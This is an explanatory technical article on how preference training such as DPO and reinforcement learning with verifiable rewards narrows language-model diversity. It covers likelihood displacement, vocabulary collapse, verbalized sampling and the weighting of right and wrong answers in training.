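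A reward model can also add biases. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes image generators that converge on one style or on overexposed pictures because these score well. It attributes this "preference mode collapse" to over-optimisation of the reward model's biases, and its remedy is to learn a correction to the reward while the image generator stays frozen. Under the formula for the target, an undeserved bonus of 0.1 makes an output about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.01, so even a small bias can matter. Unlike typicality bias, such a bonus can also favour outputs that were rare in the reference model.

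### How much of the narrowing does this explain?

Preferences can explain only part of the loss of diversity. Zhang and colleagues took versions of Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, from different stages of training and had them continue poems. The diversity score, based on embedding distance, was 45.4 per cent for the base model, 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 per cent after DPO. About 70 per cent of the total loss came before the model had seen any preference pairs. DPO then roughly halved what was left, and both its objective and typicality bias could have contributed. Karouzos and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning removed the most diversity.

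The formula also doesn't explain why stronger KL penalties made summaries less diverse in Kirk and colleagues' experiments, since a larger β should make them more diverse. This result and the collapse to a single number in the 1-or-2 task suggest that training often doesn't reach its theoretical target.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training. Their prompting method, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several responses with a probability for each. When they asked a model directly for a joke about cars five times, it gave the same joke about a fork in the road every time. Verbalized sampling produced five different jokes. They reason that a collapsed model still gives its most likely output, but that the most likely reply to this kind of prompt is a varied list.

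Their proof shows that such a list could reproduce the base model's distribution if the stated probabilities were accurate. It doesn't show that models state them accurately, but in one test, when Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states, its average stated probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced diversity scores 1.6 to 2.1 times those of direct prompting. On the poem task, Tülu 3 after DPO kept about 67 per cent of the base model's diversity with verbalized sampling, compared with 24 per cent with direct prompting.

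| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list gave nearly all of the improvement, perhaps because the model can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. Stating probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling, on simple questions, with a request for all possible answers. In one version of the test, the first 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 87 per cent of the possibilities with verbalized sampling and 93 per cent with the plain request. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 94 and 92 per cent.

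The added variety can be useful for training other models. Zhang and colleagues generated sets of 1,000 mathematics problems and fine-tuned small models on each set. Before this training, the small models' average accuracy on three tests was 32.8 per cent. It fell to 30.6 per cent after training on problems requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3 per cent with plain lists and 37.5 per cent with the best form of verbalized sampling.

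Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from verbalized sampling as smaller ones, whose writing sometimes got worse with the more complex instructions. By contrast, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that simple changes to prompts or sampling settings didn't restore enough variety in its tests on book reviews and code. The success of verbalized sampling doesn't confirm that typicality bias caused the narrowing, because asking for several different answers could help whatever the cause.

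## Where does the probability go when training pushes down rejected answers?

DPO and RLHF have the same target policy, but DPO's loss measures only the gap between a chosen answer and a rejected one. Training can widen that gap while making both answers less likely, and the probability they lose must then go to other answers. In experiments it has gone to answers that the model already gave high probability, to answers with the opposite meaning and, in extreme cases, to a single meaningless token.

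### How the gap can grow while both answers fade

The DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is the amount by which the chosen answer has gained on the rejected one, in log probability relative to the reference model. Its gradient is

−β σ(−βΔ) [ ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected) ].

A gradient descent step pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down with the same weight, βσ(−βΔ). The reference model affects only this weight, which starts at β/2 and shrinks as the gap between the answers widens. With β = 0.1, the weight falls to about 1 per cent of its starting value when Δ reaches 50. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, report that a version without the weight could make a model degenerate.

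In the sea-mammal example, the model gives "dolphin" a probability of 0.7, "whale" 0.2 and "shark" 0.1. Suppose a training pair prefers "whale" to "shark". If training raises "whale" to 0.4 and lowers "shark" to 0.004, "whale" becomes 100 times as likely as "shark". If training instead lowers "whale" to 0.1 and "shark" to 0.001, the ratio is also 100, so the DPO loss is the same. But "dolphin" falls to about 0.6 in the first case, while in the second it rises to about 0.9 and entropy drops from 0.80 to 0.33.

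*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an example in which GPT-2 Medium was trained on 100 preference pairs. The average log probability fell from −247 to −308 for the chosen answers and from −259 to −437 for the rejected ones. The gap between them grew from 12 to 129, even though both became far less likely. These changes came after 1,000 passes over the same pairs, many more than in ordinary training.

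In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the objective. If t is an answer's current probability divided by its reference probability, that answer contributes π_ref · t log t to the KL penalty. Summed over all possible answers, the penalty is lowest when every t is 1. But a preference dataset usually contains only two answers per prompt, and Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss is equally consistent with a penalty that counts only those two. For a single answer, t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best policy under the restricted penalty gives each answer in the dataset at most about 37 per cent of its reference probability. The proof shows that the loss permits this outcome, but training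 may not reach it.

### Tracking the missing probability

Ren and Sutherland tracked how probability shifted during training in Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs at a time, drawn from two public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they also measured the probability of responses outside the training pairs, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of the preferred and rejected answers, answers to other questions, and strings of random words.

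During DPO, almost every tracked response lost probability. Rephrasings of the rejected answers lost probability faster than rephrasings of the chosen ones, so the models had learned something general about the preference. The decline was worse when supervised fine-tuning before DPO had lasted longer.

To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen answer and added up the log probabilities. Over eight passes through the data, DPO raised this sum from −113 to −63. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log probability of the chosen answers by less, from −130 to −90. DPO had therefore made the next-token distributions much more peaked, as the squeezing effect predicts. The measurement doesn't show which complete texts became more likely, because at each position the model was given the preceding tokens of the chosen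 answer rather than its own continuation. The top tokens also may not form a good answer when strung together. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO begins. Although this teaches the model answers that DPO will then penalise, those answers are no longer unlikely when the penalty is applied, so it squeezes less. The table shows how often two AI judges preferred this model's responses to those of a model fine-tuned only on chosen answers, after both had the same amount of DPO.

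| Passes of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge (%) | Win rate, Claude 3 as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 47 |
| 2 | 65 | 52 |
| 4 | 69 | 60 |
| 6 | 67 | 54 |

The extra fine-tuning made the model slightly worse at first and better after DPO, although Claude rated the two models nearly even after two passes. Each row compares models after the same amount of DPO, so the table doesn't show whether the best version of one beats the best version of the other. The extra fine-tuning did reduce concentration: the top tokens gained probability more slowly, and the other responses lost it more slowly.

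### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the chosen answers' average log probability falls while the preference loss also falls. They call it benign if the probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

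Squeezing alone doesn't explain displacement. If each logit could be adjusted separately, a DPO step on two one-token answers would change only those answers' logits, and the chosen answer would always gain probability. But Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt per run, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement and had one-token answers, and the chosen token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run. The table gives the largest falls, averaged over ten runs.

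| Model | Training preference | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "No"; several forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "No"; "yes", "Yeah" |

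The fall in the first row is very large but harmless, because the model still outputs "yes", only with different capitalization or a leading space. The second row may show a gain in diversity, since a token that had 98 per cent of the probability now shares it with several others. But some of these contradict the answer training was meant to encourage.

Training on a comparison between "No" and "Never" can make "Yes" more likely because the model uses shared parameters to compute the probabilities of all three. It computes each token's logit by taking the dot product of the token's vector and the hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

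Suppose each token's vector is a single number that measures negation, with −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". If "No" is the chosen answer and "Never" the rejected one, the chosen number minus the rejected one is −1. A step of size 1 then raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers those of "No" by 1 and "Never" by 2. This makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both. For example, "Yes" could rise from a probability of 0.10 to 0.46, while "No" falls from 0.85 to 0.53 and "Never" from 0.05 to 0.01. This example ignores the changes that training also makes to the token vectors.

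For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score that they call CHES. If H_c and H_r are the sums of the model's hidden states over the chosen and rejected answers, then

CHES = H_c · H_r − H_c · H_c.

A higher score means the model represents the two answers as more alike, and it predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. When models were trained on 512-pair groups that differed in score, higher-scoring groups always had larger falls, and the chosen answers became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the falls. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one.

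The same process made two models refuse unsafe prompts less often. Razin and colleagues asked Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, marked refusals as better than compliance, and used a reward model to break ties. The models already refused often, so both responses were refusals for more than 70 per cent of prompts. Training on these pairs penalised one refusal in favour of another, and probability moved from refusals to compliant responses. Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama, with similar falls on new prompts.

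Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs also worked, but refusals fell again when more were kept. In this case, the pairs with the least contrast between answers reduced refusals the most, so removing most of the data worked better than training on all of it.

Other training pairs can also lower a chosen answer's probability. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that a single training step on one pair usually raises the probability of the chosen answer and of others with similar meanings, and suggests that such effects between pairs could cause displacement. In a small simulated task, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that the chosen answers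 gained probability when there were few prompts and lost it when there were many.

### A shift that the ranking loss barely penalises

Squeezing favours tokens that were already likely, but preference training can also promote tokens that were almost impossible. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four responses about driving. On new lists, it put the best response first 99.5 per cent of the time. Yet 89 per cent of the probability that other tokens lost had moved to one rare token, "textt", and almost every text the model wrote repeated it. When they ran the experiment on 17 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 14 of the models collapsed within six times the standard training length. Twelve of these settled on a single token, and the other two cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash".

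The collapse happened because the hidden states shifted in nearly the same way at every position, for every prompt, and for both chosen and rejected responses. A ranking loss depends on differences between responses, so a change they share barely affects it. In four collapsing runs, the shift lowered the log probability of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. A fall of 15 makes a token about 3 million times less likely.

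When Li and colleagues added the shift to the original model's hidden states, the same token took over on every new prompt. Random shifts of equal size did not do this. Subtracting half of the shift's effect on the collapsed model's logits cut the share of degenerate outputs from 100 per cent to zero. This is strong evidence that the shift caused the collapse. The collapse also differs from squeezing, because the tokens that took over had typically started out at least 24 million times less likely than the model's top choice.

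Ordinary DPO didn't collapse. Li and colleagues attribute this to how soon each loss stops pushing the preferred and rejected responses apart. Their ranking loss averages log probability over a response's tokens and keeps pushing until the gap between the two responses is about 42 per token. DPO sums the log probabilities instead, so it stops at a much smaller gap per token. SimPO, a popular variant that averages over tokens and has no reference model, stops somewhere between the two. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, with a separate reward model as the judge.

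| Loss | Training length | Gap per token where the push fades | Degenerate samples (%) | Preferred to the base model's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | Standard | 42 | 99 | 25 |
| SimPO | Standard | 2.4 | 0.7 | 7 |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | Triple | 2.4 | 80 | 7 |
| DPO | Standard | 0.3 | 3 | 68 |
| DPO | Triple | 0.3 | 1 | 66 |

Adding a reference model to the per-token loss didn't prevent the collapse, so the reference model isn't what protects DPO. SimPO's samples at the standard length were rarely repetitive, but many were strings of unrelated words, which would score as varied on a measure of distinct wording. SimPO did much better when it started from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. The judge then preferred its samples 63 per cent of the time at the standard length, but only 34 per cent at triple length.

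Across 17 training runs of Llama-2 on UltraFeedback, a separate set from the 17 base models, the models that ranked new responses more accurately tended to write worse ones. The rank correlation between accuracy and the judge's preference was −0.78, and −0.79 with a second judge. Several of the losses used in these runs drove the model to collapse, so the correlation doesn't show that better ranking usually harms a model. Still, a developer who monitors only ranking accuracy could miss a collapse.

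### Do on-policy pairs avoid the problem?

People often reply that these failures come from training on text the model did not generate itself. On-policy DPO often outperforms off-policy DPO, and Ren attributes this to weaker squeezing under on-policy sampling.

Tajwar and colleagues provide the best-known evidence. In tasks where the reward depended on length, DPO with freshly sampled pairs learned faster and reached a better result than DPO on fixed pairs or on-policy reinforcement learning. The advantage was large when the best responses were unlikely under the reference model and disappeared when they were already common. These experiments measured reward rather than diversity, but Tajwar and colleagues say that on-policy sampling and negative gradients both work because they tend to move probability quickly onto a subset of good responses, which is a reason to expect less diversity.

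On-policy pairs don't reliably prevent displacement either. Tajwar and colleagues found that both answers lost probability in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on pairs generated for the experiment. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the chosen answers gained probability. They attribute the difference to the greater contrast between those responses and to the larger model. In the refusal experiments by Razin and colleagues, pairs sampled from the models being trained also caused displacement, while pairs from a range of other models did not. Two samples from one model tend to be similar, and that similarity can outweigh the benefit of their being likely under the model.

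Still, Razin and colleagues sampled their pairs once, before training, so their experiment doesn't test resampling throughout.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, compared off-policy and on-policy training more directly. They saved models at intervals, split each update into its positive and negative parts, and calculated whether each part moved the model towards or away from its final answers. In off-policy DPO on unfamiliar prompts, the negative part first moved the model away from its final answers and later towards them. In two on-policy reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, the negative part consistently moved the model away from its final answers. Wang and colleagues take this to suggest that on-policy penalties sustain exploration, and they warn against using the squeezing caused by one update to explain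 a whole training run. But their method doesn't measure diversity, and moving away from one final answer could mean moving towards a worse one.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that, for small changes in sampling, drawing pairs more heavily from answers the model already gives high probability makes the DPO solution more concentrated, while sampling more evenly spreads it out. On-policy sampling draws likely answers more often, so it may reduce squeezing and still make the model's outputs less diverse.

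### Limiting the negative gradient

The simplest fix is to add an ordinary fine-tuning term that rewards the chosen answer. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the chosen answers largely kept their probability with such a term, although the paper didn't test whether they would have lost it without the term. Razin and colleagues found that adding the term prevented the drop in refusals but raised refusal rates less than filtering the pairs did.

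Li and colleagues tested whether this term and two related methods, DPO-Positive and N-DPO, prevent vocabulary collapse. After training three times as long, 71 to 81 per cent of the displaced probability still went to one rare token. Their own remedy excludes the shared shift from the loss and penalises it separately, and with it no token received more than 20 per cent in any of four models. The advantage is less clear in the text the models generated. On Llama-2, 2 per cent of samples were degenerate with the fine-tuning term alone, compared with 6 to 12 per cent with the new remedy. The probability figures come from positions within rejected responses, which a trained model may seldom reach when generating its own text.

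Other methods weaken the penalty when the rejected answer is already unlikely. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, multiply the rejected half of the DPO loss by

σ( (average log probability per token − floor) / τ ),

where the floor marks an answer as easy to reject and τ sets how sharply the weight changes. An answer at the floor keeps half its penalty, and one that is 4τ below it keeps about 2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues used this to train a model with 72 billion parameters that describes images. On a standard captioning test, its score for agreement with human captions was 142.6, compared with 136.9 for DPO. The method also changes the fine-tuning before DPO, and there the formula contradicts the explanation. Zhang and colleagues say that it stops training from suppressing rejected answers too much, but it actually penalises the model when those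 answers become too likely.

Pipano and colleagues change the divergence instead. Their loss, SquaredPO, replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest when an answer keeps its original probability. In effect, each answer gets its own β, which doubles if the answer's probability halves. On summaries of Reddit posts, they report competitive quality and less displacement than with DPO.

Wang and colleagues shift from mostly positive updates early in training to mostly negative ones late, which raised win rates for every model they tried. This is hard to reconcile with another of their experiments, in which removing the negative part early or the positive part late lowered win rates. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* keeps the same loss but changes how each step is computed, to damp the directions in which negative updates grow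 fastest. It reports consistent improvements over DPO on three models.

In a less encouraging independent comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with DPO and 19 variants, five times each. DPO averaged 49.8 per cent and the best variant, ORPO, reached 53.9 per cent, but no variant, including DPO-Positive, improved on DPO by a statistically significant amount after correction for the number of comparisons. With only five runs per method, the test could easily have missed real gains of a few points. It also used greedy decoding, so a variant could have preserved many more ways of solving each problem without scoring any higher.

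## Does learning from mistakes alone keep reasoning models diverse?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't need pairs of answers, so researchers can train a model on only its right answers or only its wrong ones and compare the results. In the best-known experiment, a mathematics model trained only on its mistakes became much more accurate and kept its ability to find rare solutions, while training only on right answers made its output less diverse. In other models, training on mistakes alone has lowered accuracy or produced garbled text.

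### Training on one kind of answer

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on 7,500 problems from the MATH collection. The model answered each problem eight times. Positive-only training then used just the right answers to update the model, while negative-only training used just the wrong ones. For comparison, they also trained the model with PPO and with GRPO, a common method that measures each answer's reward against the average for a group of answers to the same problem. They tested the models on new MATH problems and on problems from two competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, generating 256 answers per problem.

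| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME, Pass@1 | AIME, Pass@256 | AMC, Pass@1 | AMC, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
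| Right answers weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Negative-only training, which doesn't reward right answers, raised Pass@1 on MATH by more than 12 points. Positive-only training raised it by 11 points, but the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one when both had many attempts. On MATH it was already behind with four attempts, solving 81.6 per cent of problems compared with the untrained model's 83.7 per cent.

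The evidence that negative-only training extends what a model can solve is much weaker. After this training, the model's Pass@256 only equalled the untrained model's on MATH and AMC. On AIME it rose from 46.7 to 53.3 per cent, but AIME has only 30 problems, so the model solved 16 instead of 14. The results have no error bars, and a gain of two problems could easily be chance. The fall in Pass@256 under positive-only training is more convincing on MATH, which has a much larger test set. However, all the models used the same sampling settings, and a higher temperature might have restored some of the positive-only model's variety.

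Entropy on test problems followed a similar pattern. It stayed close to the untrained model's level under negative-only training and dropped quickly under positive-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which can either reason at length or answer more directly. They trained and tested it in the direct mode. Negative-only training brought it to a Pass@1 of 94.0 per cent and a Pass@64 of 98.0 per cent on MATH, almost the same as its scores of 94.5 and 97.8 when reasoning at length. GRPO did equally well. Positive-only training gave no improvement and lowered scores on MATH and AMC. The model already had the ability it needed, so the penalties only had to bring it out.

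The last row of the table shows a compromise that keeps the full penalty on wrong answers but multiplies the reward for right ones by 0.1. The model trained this way matched the best Pass@1 on MATH and solved 17 of the 30 AIME problems within 256 attempts. The method also remained stable in long training, whereas negative-only training made the model noticeably worse after hundreds of updates.

### Two losses with the same gradient

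The stated aims of the two methods can't explain why their results differ. Positive-only training maximises the total probability of right answers, and negative-only training minimises the total probability of wrong ones. These totals sum to one, so

P(wrong) = 1 − P(right).

The two losses, −P(right) and P(wrong), therefore differ by a constant and have the same gradient. Any weighted sum of them has a gradient in the same direction, so multiplying the rewards by 0.1 changes only the gradient's size.

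Suppose a model answers the sea-mammal question with "dolphin" with probability 0.5, "whale" with 0.2 and "shark" with 0.3. With η = 1, the exact gradient raises the logit of "dolphin" by 0.15 and that of "whale" by 0.06, and lowers that of "shark" by 0.21. Both methods produce these same changes on average over the answers the model might sample.

Individual updates differ greatly. Penalising "shark" changes the probabilities to 0.68 for "dolphin", 0.20 for "whale" and 0.12 for "shark". Rewarding "dolphin" changes them to 0.68, 0.14 and 0.18, so "whale" loses about a third of its probability even though it is also correct. Rewarding "whale" changes them to 0.31, 0.46 and 0.23. The two rewards offset each other over a very large sample, but training draws only a few answers per problem. About one in six samples of eight answers contains no "whale", and positive-only training then lowers its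 probability as if it were a mistake.

Each method starts with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts a baseline. The methods differ only in that baseline. A baseline of 0 gives positive-only training, because wrong answers then have an advantage of zero. A baseline of 1 gives negative-only training. Rewards of +0.1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones are equivalent to a baseline of 0.91, apart from their overall size.

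The baseline strongly affects how much chance disturbs the balance between the two right answers. A single sampled answer changes the log-odds of "dolphin" against "whale" by 0.09 on average, regardless of the baseline. The last column shows the standard deviation of that change.

| Training | Baseline | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
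| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| GRPO, before rescaling | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.24 |
| Right answers weighted at 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | −0.91 | 0.14 |
| Negative-only | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.14 |

The noise is more than five times as large under positive-only training as under negative-only training, with GRPO in between. Entropy loss followed the same order. Chance matters because its effects build up. Once "dolphin" becomes more likely than "whale", the model samples "whale" less often, leaving fewer opportunities for its probability to rise again. Positive-only training also keeps changing the model after it has stopped making mistakes. If every sampled answer is right, the exact gradient is zero, but each reward still moves probability towards whichever right answer the model happened to sample.

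Negative-only training also favors some right answers over others. Because of the squeezing effect, one full step against "shark" raises the odds of "dolphin" over "whale" from 2.5 to 3.4. Negative-only training also has the opposite weakness from positive-only training. If every sampled answer is wrong, the exact gradient is again zero, but the penalties still push the model away from whatever it has just written.

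Other details of the training also break the equality. Zhu and colleagues averaged the loss over the tokens in each answer, so tokens in long answers counted for less. They used each batch for several updates, and only the first was fully on-policy. Their method, like PPO and GRPO, uses clipping, which stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by a fifth since sampling and stops penalising it once its probability has fallen by a fifth. They turned off a standard step that rescales advantages around their average, because it would have set every advantage to zero when all the rewards were the same. The one-sided methods had no KL penalty, while PPO and GRPO had a small one. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these choices from those of sampling noise.

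### Where training on mistakes breaks down

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested whether the result holds for other models. They trained three models for 300 steps on a different set of mathematics problems and compared the results with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On the mathematics model from the earlier study, training on only correct or only incorrect answers helped, but training on both worked better. With 32 attempts per problem, training on only incorrect answers just matched DAPO.

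The results were worse for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's solutions. Training on either kind of answer alone lowered its accuracy, which fell further as training continued. Negative-only training reduced accuracy on new problems less than positive-only training did, even though it led to lower rewards on the training problems.

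Positive-only training led Qwen3-8B-Base, which had only been pretrained, to guess answers instead of working through problems. Under negative-only training, its rewards fluctuated without improving and its output became garbled, so it still could not solve most test problems. Tang and colleagues explain that repeated penalties moved probability from likely tokens to others, including irrelevant ones. A model that is usually wrong receives the most penalties, and these give it no example of a better answer.

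Training systems usually generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same token. Tang and colleagues found that training on wrong answers widened this gap, and that giving those answers more weight widened it further. The gap can make training unstable because the updates rely on probabilities that don't quite match the ones used to generate the text.

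The extra variety may also be of little use. Tang and colleagues measured novelty by counting short runs of words that had never appeared in the model's earlier answers. Negative-only training produced the most and positive-only training the fewest, but garbled text would also score highly on this measure.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, provide clearer evidence that higher entropy need not help. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with GRPO, and in separate runs updated the model using only the tokens with positive advantages or only those with negative advantages. They tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks, one coding benchmark and one instruction-following benchmark, generating 64 answers to each question.

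| Training | Final entropy | Mathematics, Pass@1 | Mathematics, Pass@64 | Code and instructions, Pass@1 | Code and instructions, Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 13.2 | 55.3 |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 21.1 | 52.5 |
| Positive advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 | 19.6 | 52.5 |
| Negative advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 18.7 | 44.3 |

Entropy before training was about 0.37, so training on negative advantages more than doubled it. This model had the highest Pass@64 of the four on mathematics, the kind of problem it had trained on. On code and instructions, its Pass@64 was 11 points below the untrained model's and the lowest of all the methods in the study, even though the penalties had made its output less predictable there too.

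This experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the signal's sign. GRPO gives its largest penalties on problems the model usually solves and its largest rewards on problems it usually fails, so removing either the penalties or the rewards also changes which problems affect training most.

Training on mistakes can make a model more confident. When Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on negative advantages only, the average probability it assigned to its own answers rose for both right and wrong answers. They had expected the penalties to lower these probabilities. The squeezing effect is one possible explanation, but they didn't test it.

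### How much weight should mistakes get?

Training on only right or only wrong answers can do harm, so later methods use both and adjust the balance. On the mathematics model, Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages of one kind of answer by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 and left the other kind unchanged. More weight on right answers made rewards rise and entropy fall faster, and made answers shorter. More weight on wrong answers had the opposite effects.

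Tang and colleagues found that doubling the weight on right answers gave similar results to halving the weight on wrong ones, so the ratio mattered more than the sizes of the weights. Accuracy on new problems was highest when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones. This is much closer to equal weighting than the ratio of 0.1 that Zhu and colleagues used. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because Tang and colleagues scaled advantages, which already depend on how often the model succeeds, while Zhu and colleagues scaled raw rewards.

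A fixed ratio may not suit a whole training run. Jin and colleagues raised the weight on positive advantages whenever entropy was above a target of 0.2 and lowered it whenever entropy was below, which held entropy close to 0.2. This was about ten times the entropy under ordinary GRPO, but the gains were small. Average accuracy on mathematics was 45.7 per cent, compared with 45.0 for GRPO, and Pass@64 was 73.2, compared with 71.3.

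### Likely and unlikely tokens

Tang and colleagues also tested the four cases, rewarding or penalising likely or unlikely tokens, during real training. They took either the most likely or the least likely 20 per cent of tokens in right or wrong answers and multiplied their advantages by 5 or 0.2.

The results matched what the calculation for a single update predicts. Entropy fell faster when training gave more weight to likely tokens in right answers or unlikely tokens in wrong answers. It rose when training gave more weight to unlikely tokens in right answers or likely tokens in wrong ones. Because these runs changed one group of tokens at a time, they are stronger evidence for these four effects than a comparison between whole training methods.

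When Tang and colleagues instead chose tokens at points where the model was confident about what came next, extra weight on penalties made entropy fall faster. This result is harder to explain, because most tokens at such points are very likely, and one might expect penalties on them to raise entropy. Perhaps the few unlikely tokens had more influence, since penalties push hardest on those.

Jin and colleagues varied GRPO's clipping limits, which cap how much each batch can change a token's probability. With the ordinary limit of 20 per cent for both rewards and penalties, final entropy was 0.018. Raising the limit on rewards to 28 per cent increased it to 0.54, while raising the limit on penalties to 28 per cent gave 0.016. Lowering the limit on penalties to 12 per cent gave 0.047. They explain that the limits mainly affect unlikely tokens, so a looser limit on rewards lets rare good tokens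 become more common, while a looser limit on penalties lets rare bad tokens become even rarer.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *UloRL* that right answers reduce entropy mainly through tokens the model has already mastered. They excluded from training every token in a right answer to which the model already gave a probability of at least 0.99. Entropy gradually fell under ordinary training in three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, but rose in all three when the mastered tokens were excluded.

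A reward can raise the logit of such a token by at most 0.01 when η = 1, so each one has little effect, but a long solution contains many of them. The experiment also changed the balance between rewards and penalties, because equally likely tokens in wrong answers still received penalties and no rewards offset them. This imbalance would raise entropy even if rewards for mastered tokens had been harmless. Because entropy kept climbing, Du and colleagues settled on leaving these tokens out only when entropy was below a chosen target, which kept it roughly stable.

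Tang and colleagues built a method on the two cases that raise entropy. At the start of training, it doubles the advantages of the least likely tokens in right answers and the most likely tokens in wrong ones. This extra weight then falls to zero over 200 steps. For Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy on five tests was 48.7 per cent, compared with 44.1 for DAPO and 45.3 for the method that weights right answers at 0.1. The scores are probably somewhat too high for every method, because Tang and colleagues used the same five tests to pick the best saved version of each model. On three mathematics tests, removing either half of the method lowered scores by about 2.4 points, and keeping the extra weight throughout training lowered them by 1.4.

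### Does the entropy formula hold in real training?

The four cases follow from the covariance formula, δH ≈ −η Cov(log p, p·A). Jin and colleagues tested it directly by repeating five of their training runs, including the two with only positive or only negative advantages, and recording the covariance and the change in entropy at each step. The formula implies that the two should move together, but they were generally only weakly correlated. A simpler version that uses the advantage alone in the covariance did no better.

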